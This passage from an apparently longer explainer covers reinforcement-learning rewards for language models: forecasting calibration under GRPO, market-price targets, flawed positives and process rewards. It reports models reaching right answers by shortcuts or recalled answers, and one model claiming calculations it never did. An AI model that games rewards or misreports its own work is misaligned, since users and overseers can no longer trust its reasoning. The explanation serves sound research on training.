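| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Combining forecasts can't explain much of this improvement, because a model trained on the same questions with another algorithm reached 0.192. Xu and colleagues warn that reported gains in this field may reflect contamination rather than forecasting ability, but Turtel and colleagues took precautions that make this less likely here.

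In a simulation that bought one share in every market, on whichever side the model's forecast favoured, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. If the market prices were right and the questions were independent, the total profit would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $14. Chance alone would rarely produce a $52 profit, but the $13 gap between the models is weak evidence that the trained model was the better trader.

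Training on past events always risks leaking their outcomes to the model unnoticed. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training on events that had not yet happened. Every evening, its system selected 500 of about 2,000 candidate questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The model searched the web and gave four separate forecasts for each question. The following evening, the system looked up the results, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the model.

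Han and colleagues trained three small models in this way for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose, while Brier loss and calibration error fell, but the gains are hard to interpret. The models could read prediction-market odds, so they may have learned to look up what other people thought. All 500 test forecasts also came from one day, and some of the events may share causes. About 36% of questions were dropped from training because their answers couldn't be retrieved the next evening, so a model would get no credit for foreseeing that an event might be postponed.

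A developer can also get more training from each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their model on a single date for each of 1,028 events and another on 3,965 combinations of event and date. The average Brier loss was 0.668 for the first version and 0.626 for the second, and the improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates teach the model how confident to be with different amounts of evidence, but they don't average out luck, because every forecast of an event is scored against the same outcome.

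### Arithmetic with coin-flip answers

Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so it is hard to see how much harm the luck does. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, avoided this problem by adding luck to school arithmetic. He trained a small model on problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. The first depended on how close the model came to the true answer. The second replaced the true answer with 100 or 0 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so 62 became 100 with a probability of 62%. The third checked only that the response had the right format.

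| What the reward depended on | Share of answers that were exactly right |
|---|---|
| True answer | 0.75 |
| Format only | 0.675 |
| Coin flip | about 0.65 |

The coin-flip figure is an average over several runs after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The model clearly learned more from the true answer than from the coin flips. Levy concludes that the coin flips were usually worse than having no information about the answer, but a difference of one standard deviation is weak support for that.

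The same coin flip determines the score of every response to a problem. Suppose the true answer is 62 and the flip sets the target to 100. A response of 75 then has a loss of 0.0625 and the correct response has a loss of 0.144, so the algorithm reinforces the wrong one. Sampling more responses to the same problem doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same flip. The effect of chance averages out only across problems, and 512 problems is not many. The measure is also strict, since it counts a response of 60 as wrong even though that response adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss.

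Levy had already tried training on real events that had resolved, using questions from two forecasting sites and old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models settled on 50% for every question, which Levy blamed on noise in the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues got much better results from training on outcomes, using news headlines and a model the same size as Levy's largest, so noise can't always prevent this kind of training from working. They had also changed the training algorithm, which mattered a great deal.

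### How GRPO turns an honest 70% into near certainty

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training language models to solve maths problems. It has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a reward. From each reward, it subtracts the group's average, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

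Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04. If it doesn't, they are −0.36, −0.49 and −0.64. The table shows these rewards after the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and then each forecast's average reward with and without the division.

| Forecast | Reward minus average, event happens | Reward minus average, event doesn't happen | Expected result without division | Expected result with division |
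|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the best-scoring forecast from the honest one to 80%. The standard deviation is 0.114 when the event doesn't happen and 0.049 when it does, so the division reduces the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward for it.

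Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. In a group of G answers, an answer's reward minus the group's average equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its reward and the average reward of the *other* answers. Those other rewards don't depend on this answer, so subtracting their average is like subtracting a baseline forecaster's score from Ann's, which doesn't affect her incentives. The factor (1 − 1/G) only makes every update slightly smaller.

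The division is also harmless when a question has one fixed right answer. The algorithm divides all the scores for a question by the same number, which changes how much that question counts but not which answer scores highest. It also keeps updates similar in size, which can make training more stable. The division causes problems when the outcome is random, because the number it divides by then depends on that outcome.

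Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting distortion. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ their standard deviation if it doesn't. In a large group of answers based on the same evidence, GRPO pushes the model towards

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

instead of towards p. (This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

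Now suppose the model's forecasts cluster closely around an honest 70%, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the Brier reward for a forecast r is −(1 − r)², which changes at a rate of 2(1 − r), or 0.6 at r = 0.7. So σ₁ is about 0.6s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −r², which changes at a rate of 2r, or 1.4, so σ₀ is about 1.4s. The spread s cancels, and the target is

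(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) = 0.845.

The reward now pushes a model that was giving the right probability towards 84.5%. If its forecasts move there and cluster again, the target moves to 92.7%, then to 96.7%, and so on towards 100%. In general, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently gives. Whenever an event is more likely than not, the target is above the current forecast, so the reward pushes the forecast past the true probability. When an event is less likely than not, the reward pushes the forecast towards 0% in the same way.

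Suppose a model forecasts 70% for an event that happens 70% of the time. Under the plain Brier reward, the forecast is pushed up with a force of 0.6 when the event happens and down with a force of 1.4 when it doesn't. Multiplied by how often each occurs, the pushes balance at 0.42. The division makes both forces equal, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and move the forecast toward certainty. The linear rule creates the same incentive.

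Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. A rule that makes honest reporting best at every probability must have upward and downward forces in the ratio (1 − r) to r, or they wouldn't balance at an honest forecast. Any smooth, strictly proper rule, including the logarithmic rule, therefore gives the same target of 84.5% for closely clustered forecasts.

### Testing the distortion

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this effect in experiments. They first trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each of 20 categories of question. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, and the reward was the logarithmic score. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to predict 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Without the division, it learned the true rates.

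They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on real biology experiments. The model had to estimate the probability that disrupting one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in a cell. They tested it on genes whose disruption it had not seen in training.

| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
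|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |

Accuracy here is the share of events for which the model gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance. It hardly changes, because raising a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change which outcome the model favours. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, compare rewards with a baseline but don't divide by the spread of rewards in the group, and both produced well-calibrated models.

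Bereket and Leskovec also found that the distortion grows during training. The division makes little difference while a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1% and 99%. Once they begin to cluster around the true probability, GRPO overrates the forecasts that are too confident, and the effect gets stronger as the model shifts toward them. This may be why calibration still improved when Han and colleagues used GRPO for eight days, since a short run can correct a poorly calibrated model before the distortion becomes large.

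Turtel and colleagues saw the same thing with real events. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The model gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, after reasoning that the chance was "almost zero". Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or produced gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for both.

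Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on a large model. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using both the Brier and the logarithmic reward, and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average Brier loss on the same 0-to-2 scale as before. The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Reward used in training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
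| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division left the model with a higher loss than it started with. About half the gap in the Brier row comes from failures to produce a usable forecast, each of which counted as a loss of 2. The version trained with the division failed 121 times out of 3,188, compared with 3 times for the other version. Failures were rare in both versions in the logarithmic row and explain none of the gap there. Removing the division did not cause the instability that Turtel and colleagues reported, possibly because the model or the rest of the training differed.

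When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the model's forecasts had become too extreme. This fits the formula for yes-or-no events. But most of the questions had more than two possible outcomes, and for those the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. The formula gives only the direction of the next update, and it assumes that all the answers in a group use the same evidence. In training, the model researched each attempt separately, so the experiment supports the theory but does not test it exactly.

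Some of the damage that Levy attributed to noise in his arithmetic experiment may have come from the algorithm. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that he had used standard GRPO throughout, regretted not noticing the problem himself, and believed it weakened his outcome-based results. The comparison is unfair because the division in standard GRPO is harmless when the reward uses the true answer, but pushes a forecast of 62 towards 100 when the reward uses coin flips. The division usually makes forecasts more extreme, so it is less clear that it explains the models that said 50% to everything.

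### Market prices instead of outcomes

A developer who wants to keep luck out of the reward can replace the outcome with a prediction market's price at the time of the forecast. If the price is 65%, the reward might be the negative squared distance between the model's forecast and 0.65. The model then scores highest by forecasting 65%, whether or not the event happens.

Levy did this with the 512 Polymarket questions with the most betting, and gave the models short summaries of the relevant news. Levy scored the models by their expected logarithmic loss, treating the market price as the true probability. The smallest model's loss fell from 1.66 to 0.42, and two larger models reached 0.31 and 0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that had not received this training, scored 0.62. A few summaries mentioned the market price, but Levy calculates that this could have changed the gap between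 any two models by at most 0.039.

The small models became better than Claude at predicting market prices, which is not the same as predicting what would happen. They were also easily misled. Given a summary with the false claim that events had already settled a question about an Israel–Iran ceasefire as "yes", a trained model answered 100% while the market price was below 1%. Levy's results also don't show that a model learns more from prices than from outcomes, because his runs with real outcomes used different questions and a different source of information.

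*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice between training on outcomes and training on market prices should depend on how many similar events the model can learn from. For a rare event such as a presidential election, one outcome is weak evidence of the probability, and the market price is probably closer. The average of many outcomes can be more accurate than the market when events are common.

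Suppose a type of event has a true probability of 70% and the market price is always 65%. The price's squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, regardless of the number of events. A single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21, and the average of n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. After 84 events, the average outcome is expected to be a more accurate estimate than the price. If the market were off by only 2 points, this would take 525 events. The calculation applies only to errors that the market repeats. Errors that vary at random between markets would also average out, and faster than the luck in the outcomes.

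A model trained only on market prices copies their repeated errors, and Lee and colleagues point out that it would struggle to beat the market. It also can't learn from events that nobody has bet on, and prices may be unreliable in markets with few participants.

Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using prices and outcomes together. If the reward gives equal weight to the squared distance from the price and the squared distance from the outcome, the best forecast is halfway between the price and the true probability. For example, if the price is 60% and the true probability is 70%, the best forecast is 65%. This mixture halves the market's error and reduces the variance that luck adds to the target to a quarter. Halawi and colleagues used a different mixture in 2024. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 points of the market price on the side of the actual outcome. With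 a price of 60%, that means 60% to 75% if the event happens and 45% to 60% if it doesn't. Used as a reward, this rule would favour copying the market, because a forecast of 60% would always count as correct.

A developer can also train a model on a later market price instead of the outcome. Suppose the market gives a shipment a 70% chance of arriving on time. There is a 60% chance that tomorrow's news from the port will raise the price to 90%, and a 40% chance that it will lower the price to 40%. Tomorrow's price averages 70%, with a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. The later price is therefore a less noisy target that already reflects some of what happened, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the ship. The model would still inherit any error that the market keeps making after the news arrives.

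## Does rewarding correct answers teach sound reasoning?

A maths problem has a fixed answer, so chance doesn't affect which answer is rewarded, but faulty reasoning can still reach that answer by luck. In one problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the task is to find the lower limit of a squared diagonal across a family of rhombuses, which is 480. The language model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly treated the rhombus as a square, whose squared diagonal is 960. It then made a second mistake, about the position of a point, which halved the result, so it answered 480.

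A response like this, with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning, is a *flawed positive*. It receives the full reward when only the answer is scored, so training on that reward might teach a model to reason badly. But training might still favor sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

### Why sound reasoning usually earns more

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers tends to favor sound reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce a correct answer, and that the model answers each question enough times for the group's average reward to be a stable baseline.

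Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a four-option question. The reasoning is sound in 300 of them, and 90% of those reach the right answer. The other 700 are guesses, and 25% of those are right. The reward then goes to 270 sound attempts and 175 lucky guesses, so about 39% of the rewarded attempts are guesses.

The average reward is 0.445. A lucky guess scores 1, which puts it 0.555 above the average, exactly as far as a sound attempt that succeeds. But three guesses in four score 0, which puts them 0.445 below. The expected *advantage* of an attempt, meaning its reward minus the group's average, is

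- 0.9 × 0.555 − 0.1 × 0.445 = +0.455 for a sound attempt
- 0.25 × 0.555 − 0.75 × 0.445 = −0.195 for a guess.

Training therefore makes sound attempts more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. This happens because unlucky guesses reduce guessing more than lucky ones increase it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.5, which roughly doubles both figures but doesn't change their signs.

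In general, if a share p of attempts is sound, the expected advantage before the division is (1 − p)(a − b) for sound attempts and −p(a − b) for unsound ones. The expected update therefore favours sound reasoning whenever a is greater than b, but a smaller gap weakens the effect. If b were 0.8 in the example, 67% of the rewarded attempts would be unsound, and the advantages would shrink to +0.07 and −0.03. Training would still favour sound reasoning, but slowly, and chance could easily hide the difference in a small group. If no attempts are sound, the expected advantage of unsound attempts is zero, and there is no sound reasoning to reinforce.

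### When a shortcut earns more

The result reverses if unsound reasoning is right more often than sound reasoning. On a hard problem, a valid method may involve so much algebra that it succeeds only 60% of the time. Suppose 30% of attempts use that method and 70% use a shortcut that works 95% of the time, such as recalling the answer from a copy of the problem in the training data. Sound attempts then have an expected advantage of −0.245, while shortcut attempts have one of +0.105, so training makes the shortcut more common.

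Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail. A model can pick up biases in its earlier training that happen to produce right answers, and rewarding those answers could reinforce the biases. A model may also recall an answer instead of working it out. On another problem from the same competition, about a tetrahedron, Qwen2.5-32B set up two incorrect formulas, solved neither, claimed to have calculated the values, and gave the correct answer of 104, probably because it had seen the problem before.

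Unsound attempts can also have low average accuracy while including a shortcut that always works. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 30 use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, 60 are guesses and are right 25% of the time, and 10 use a shortcut that is always right. Unsound attempts are right only 36% of the time on average, so a is well above b and the theorem applies. The average reward is 0.52, which gives guesses an expected advantage of −0.27, sound attempts +0.38, and the shortcut +0.48. At first, training makes both sound reasoning and the shortcut more common, but the shortcut grows faster. Once it has pushed the average reward above 0.9, sound attempts earn less than the average and training starts to suppress them. The theorem's condition can therefore hold at the start of training and fail later.

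The theorem covers any trait that goes along with correct answers, and training favours sound reasoning only to the extent that it is such a trait. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on the correctness of its answers, grew longer during training. If long responses are right more often, training favours length, and on easy problems it may produce needless deliberation.

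### How the answer options change the odds

The format of a question affects how often unsound reasoning succeeds. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, study this in multiple-choice training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.) They treat unsound reasoning as a mixture of blind guessing and a systematic preference among the options:

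b = (1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the right option when the model isn't guessing blindly. Suppose n is 4 and λ is 0.5. If the wrong options are so implausible that s is 0.9, then b = 0.45 + 0.125 = 0.575. If the wrong options match common mistakes and s drops to 0.1, then b = 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from blind guessing. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, flawed positives would make up 60% of rewarded attempts in the first case and 31% in the second.

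Guo and colleagues checked this by measuring flawed positives as a share of all responses. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged the answers and the reasoning, and people verified its judgements. Going from two options to ten cut the share from 24.1% to 9.5% in 400 pairs of responses. Making the wrong options more tempting cut it from 26.0% to 11.0% in 200 pairs. Each share is b multiplied by the rate at which the tested model reasons badly. If 60% of responses were unsound with either number of options, b would have fallen from about 0.40 to 0.16.

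They also trained two small models on 8,004 ten-option exam questions from a collection called MMLU-Pro. In some versions they kept only the right answer and one wrong answer, which was either picked at random or the one the model chose most often or least often when it made a mistake. The table shows accuracy on 1,413 other questions with all ten options.

| Options in the training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
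|---|---|---|
| Right answer and the least tempting wrong one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Right answer and a random wrong one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Right answer and the most tempting wrong one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All ten | 58.6% | 50.1% |

When trained with the least tempting wrong option, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt and their responses grew shorter, which fits the idea that they stopped reasoning and started eliminating wrong options. Replacing a random wrong option with the most tempting one raised each model's score by less than a percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points in each score.

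The number of options had a less simple effect. On two-option test questions, the Llama model scored 80.3% after training on questions with two options and 77.0% after training on questions with ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that using the same number of options in training and testing matters more than the number itself. But a model can also get two-option questions right by eliminating the wrong answer, so we can't tell from these scores which model reasons better.

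A wrong option written to be tempting can turn out to be correct. In 35,000 rounds of writing new wrong options for medical questions, a model produced 652 that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. Guo and colleagues screened these out because the reward would otherwise have penalised correct responses. After training on the new options, the Qwen model averaged 42.6% accuracy on five medical tests, compared with 40.9% after training on the original ones. The Llama model averaged 51.9%, compared with 49.5%.

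### How common flawed positives are

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, gave competition-style maths questions to three models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Among the responses that reached the right answer, 20% to 40% contained at least one logically invalid step.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this mismatch between answer and reasoning is extremely rare in mathematics but common when a model has to explain which of two responses is better. In one of their examples, a person and a model both preferred the first of two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. The person chose it because the second contained historical errors, but the model described both as factually correct and praised the first for its structure.

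Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, trained a model on questions about images. When they asked how many horses were in a picture, a model correctly answered four, but it had missed one horse and counted another that wasn't there. In one round of training, about 8.9% of all responses were flawed positives, meaning they had the right answer but faulty reasoning. That is roughly 15% of the responses with a right answer.

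| Study | Task | Flawed share of correct answers | Judge of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Maths, three initial models | 20–40% | Qwen3-32B |
| Ding and colleagues | AIME 2025 maths, trained 32B model | 10.9% | Qwen3-32B |
| Ding and colleagues | Multiple-choice science, same 32B model | 45.7% | Qwen3-32B |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH-500 maths | extremely low | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a reference solution |
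| Wang and colleagues | Choosing the better of two responses | 26–44% for three named models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a person's critique |
| Lu and colleagues | Questions about images | about 15% | Two Qwen3-VL models |

Answer format explains some of the spread. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, offers four options per question. Ding and colleagues used the same model and the same judge for both, and the flawed share was about four times as high on the science test. The subjects also differ, so format may not account for the whole gap. When the task is to choose between two responses, a blind guess succeeds half the time.

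The share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning also depends on the model's ability. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 5% of the time. If 95% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, only 0.3% of its correct answers come from unsound reasoning. If 10% do, the figure is 33%. MATH-500 is fairly easy for current models, and Wen and colleagues found that even Qwen2.5-32B, before any training on correct answers, could solve such problems within a few tries. Ding and colleagues used harder questions, and one of their models had not yet had that training. The "extremely low" and 20% to 40% rates can therefore both be right.

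The studies also apply different standards. Ding and colleagues count a solution as flawed if it has a single invalid step, even if the rest of the solution doesn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues compare a model's criticisms with those a person wrote, so a valid point the person didn't think of can count against the model. Their figures for choices between two responses may therefore be too high.

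### How reliable the judges are

Checking thousands of long solutions by hand would cost too much, so all these studies rely mainly on language models to judge the reasoning. Ding and colleagues tested possible judges on solutions with known errors. Qwen3-32B caught 91% of the flawed responses, and 85% of the responses it flagged were flawed. If those rates carried over to the training data and the judge flagged 30% of responses, the true share of flawed responses would be about 28%. The rates may not carry over, because a judge's flags are less often right when flaws are rarer. A smaller judge caught 98% of the flawed responses, but only 69% of its flags were right. Ding and colleagues found that judges of this kind often flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

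They also read 20 correct responses from each test themselves. For the 32B model, they found flaws in 4 of 20 on AIME 2024, 1 of 20 on AIME 2025 and 10 of 20 on the science test. These results match the judge's on where flaws are common. The samples are too small to confirm the exact percentages. For example, 4 flawed responses in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%.

Judging a critique is harder than judging a proof. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. Asked directly whether each critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 36 of the labels, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini matched 24, about as many as a coin flip would. Gemini matched 45 when it instead compared each critique's main points with a person's critique. The figures in the table come from this second method, which was checked on only 49 examples.

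Lu and colleagues counted a response as a flawed positive only if two models both rejected it. They then read 1,000 of these cases and confirmed errors in 95.8%. False alarms were therefore rare, but this check did not measure how many flawed responses both judges accepted. In a further test on 30,000 of the cases, the two judges flagged only 50% and 55% when they had only the final answer to compare with, and 82% when they had a full reference solution. The comparison favours the reference solution, because one of the judges had used it to select the cases. Even so, judges given only the final answer probably miss many flaws, and Ding and colleagues' published judging instructions supply only that.

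### What happens to the reasoning during training

Rewarding a model for correct answers makes it do better on the first attempt. But in an influential 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues found that the original model often catches up when both get many attempts. They inferred that such training teaches no new reasoning and only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues reply that counting a question as solved after one success in many attempts gives too much credit to luck. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts on a given question. They therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B clearly outperformed the original on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result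 is more convincing because those problems came out after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of maths problems and absent on a set with many physics questions.

The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, which checked each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one check, most checks, or all checks to pass. They say at least one rule gave the right verdict in every difficult case they studied by hand. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because whenever the checks disagree, the first and last rules give opposite verdicts and one of them must be right. The judge's instructions also count missing steps as errors, which may put the original model at a disadvantage if it writes shorter solutions. The lead held up under the strictest rule, but its size depends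 on how accurate the judge is.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves on 17,000 maths questions. Among responses with a correct answer, the share with sound reasoning rose slowly from the earliest steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, accuracy improved faster than reasoning.

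Ding and colleagues saw no such improvement. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same collection of questions. Its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. That share did fall when they sorted questions by how often a model got them right and treated the groups as stages of learning. But this method compares hard questions with easy ones at a single point in time, so the training run is better evidence of what training does.

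Reasoning can improve even if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant. Suppose a model goes from 30% correct answers to 60%, and 30% of the correct answers rest on flawed reasoning throughout. Correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 21% of all attempts to 42%, as Wen and colleagues would predict. But correct answers with flawed reasoning also double, from 9% to 18%. If sound reasoning always reaches the right answer, b, the chance that flawed reasoning does so, rises from 9/79, or 11%, to 18/58, or 31%. Wen and colleagues expected b to fall during training, and its rise makes later progress slower.

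To test whether flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) do harm, Ding and colleagues penalized them as heavily as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. The researchers conclude that rewarding flawed positives helps early in training, when the model can rarely solve a problem properly and a partly valid attempt is the best available example, but holds the model back later.

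Lu and colleagues also tested the harm by training a model to imitate 50,000 responses. When they raised the share of responses that reached correct answers through flawed reasoning from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on one visual maths test and from 63.1% to 61.3% on another. Accuracy hardly changed on a test of fine detail in images. The harm seems real but modest for reasoning tasks, and every trained version still beat the original model on both maths tests.

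Flawed-aware policy optimisation, the method that gives *FAPO* its name, tries to keep the early benefit of rewarding flawed positives, which are correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. A correct and sound response gets 1, a flawed positive gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. Suppose that early in training, one attempt in ten is correct and sound, two are flawed positives and seven are wrong. The average reward is −0.6, so a flawed positive is 0.6 above the average and training encourages it. Later, with five sound, two flawed and three wrong, the average is +0.2, so a flawed positive is 0.2 below the average and training discourages it. The switch happens automatically when sound, correct responses outnumber wrong ones.

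With this reward, the 32B model scored 42.4% on AIME 2024 and 33.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.9% and 29.5% under ordinary training on correct answers. A smaller model scored 39.6 when the switch came earlier, at the point where sound responses were half as common as wrong ones, compared with 36.8 with the standard switch and 32.1 with ordinary training. Flawed positives may therefore help only for a short period.

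The new reward reduced flawed reasoning much more in mathematics than in science. The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice science test. All the training questions were mathematical, so the model had never lost reward for guessing among four options.

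## Can the reasoning itself be scored?

To reward flawed positives less, a developer needs a way to spot them. Ding and colleagues had a language model read each solution, which made their reward partly a process reward. Developers build process rewards in four main ways, and the same solution can score very differently under each.

Suppose a ticket costs $12 and children pay half price. The question asks what two adults and three children pay, and the right answer is $42. A model writes:

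1. Two adults pay 2 × $12 = $24.
2. Three children pay 3 × $6 = $16.
3. The total is $24 + $16 = $42.

Step 2 should give $18, and the sum in step 3 should give $40. The final answer is still right, so an outcome reward gives full credit.

The first method uses human labels. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, then counted the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which here gives the labels 1, 0, 0. People can't label every solution a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a *process reward model* or step scorer, to predict the labels.

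Another method estimates the chance of success after each step. The developer cuts the solution off there, has the model finish it many times, and counts how often it reaches $42. This might happen 90% of the time after step 1, 30% after step 2, since some attempts would correct the slip, and 100% after step 3, because the answer is already there. The method needs no human labels, but if each step earns the change in this chance, step 3 earns 0.7 for a false sum that reaches the right answer by luck.

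A *rubric* is a list of points to check, often written for one problem. A rubric for this problem might give 3 points for the adults' total, 2 for halving the price, 3 for the children's total and 2 for a correct sum. The solution would get 5 out of 10.

Finally, a model can judge the solution as a whole. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tell their judge to give 0.5 for partly valid reasoning with noticeable gaps and 0.2 for largely flawed reasoning with major errors, and a judge could defend either score here.

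| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | – | – | – | 1 |
| Human labels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 if every step must be right |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 after the last step |
| Rubric | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Model judge | – | – | – | 0.2 or 0.5 |

Developers usually have to combine step scores into one number. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the scores, which gives 0.09. Other developers take the lowest score (0.2), the last one (0.5) or the average (0.53).

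Scoring steps can also help when a model almost never gets the right answer. If it succeeds 0.5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about 96% of the time, and an outcome reward then gives the training algorithm nothing to compare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found this when they rewarded models only for producing one particular sentence. A model that started with a chance of about 3.5% learned to produce it, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. For a competition problem, they had a judge give partial credit for any of five parts of the solution. They conclude that accurate partial credit can teach a model things it almost never did before, though they call their set-up idealised because the judge had to grade only one problem.

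### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained language models on primary-school word problems. Rewarding final answers worked about as well as having the model imitate people's worked solutions, with wrong answers on 16.6% of problems for the first method and 14.8% for the second. The models differed more in their reasoning. When the outcome-trained model answered correctly, its reasoning contained a mistake 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on human solutions and step labels. The 12.4% figure is rough, since it would be 2.1% if two annotators had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one were enough.

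Uesato and colleagues also trained a scorer to predict only whether the final answer would be right. To their surprise, its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. Training a model against this scorer, instead of directly on final answers, cut the share of correct answers with mistakes in their steps to 5.5%. Sound steps usually go with right answers, so a scorer can learn something about steps from answers alone. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to these problems.

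Lightman and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Choosing among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from new exams, a scorer trained on step labels picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers. Because the two scorers had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, with labels from a large scorer instead of humans. Training on steps again gave better results.

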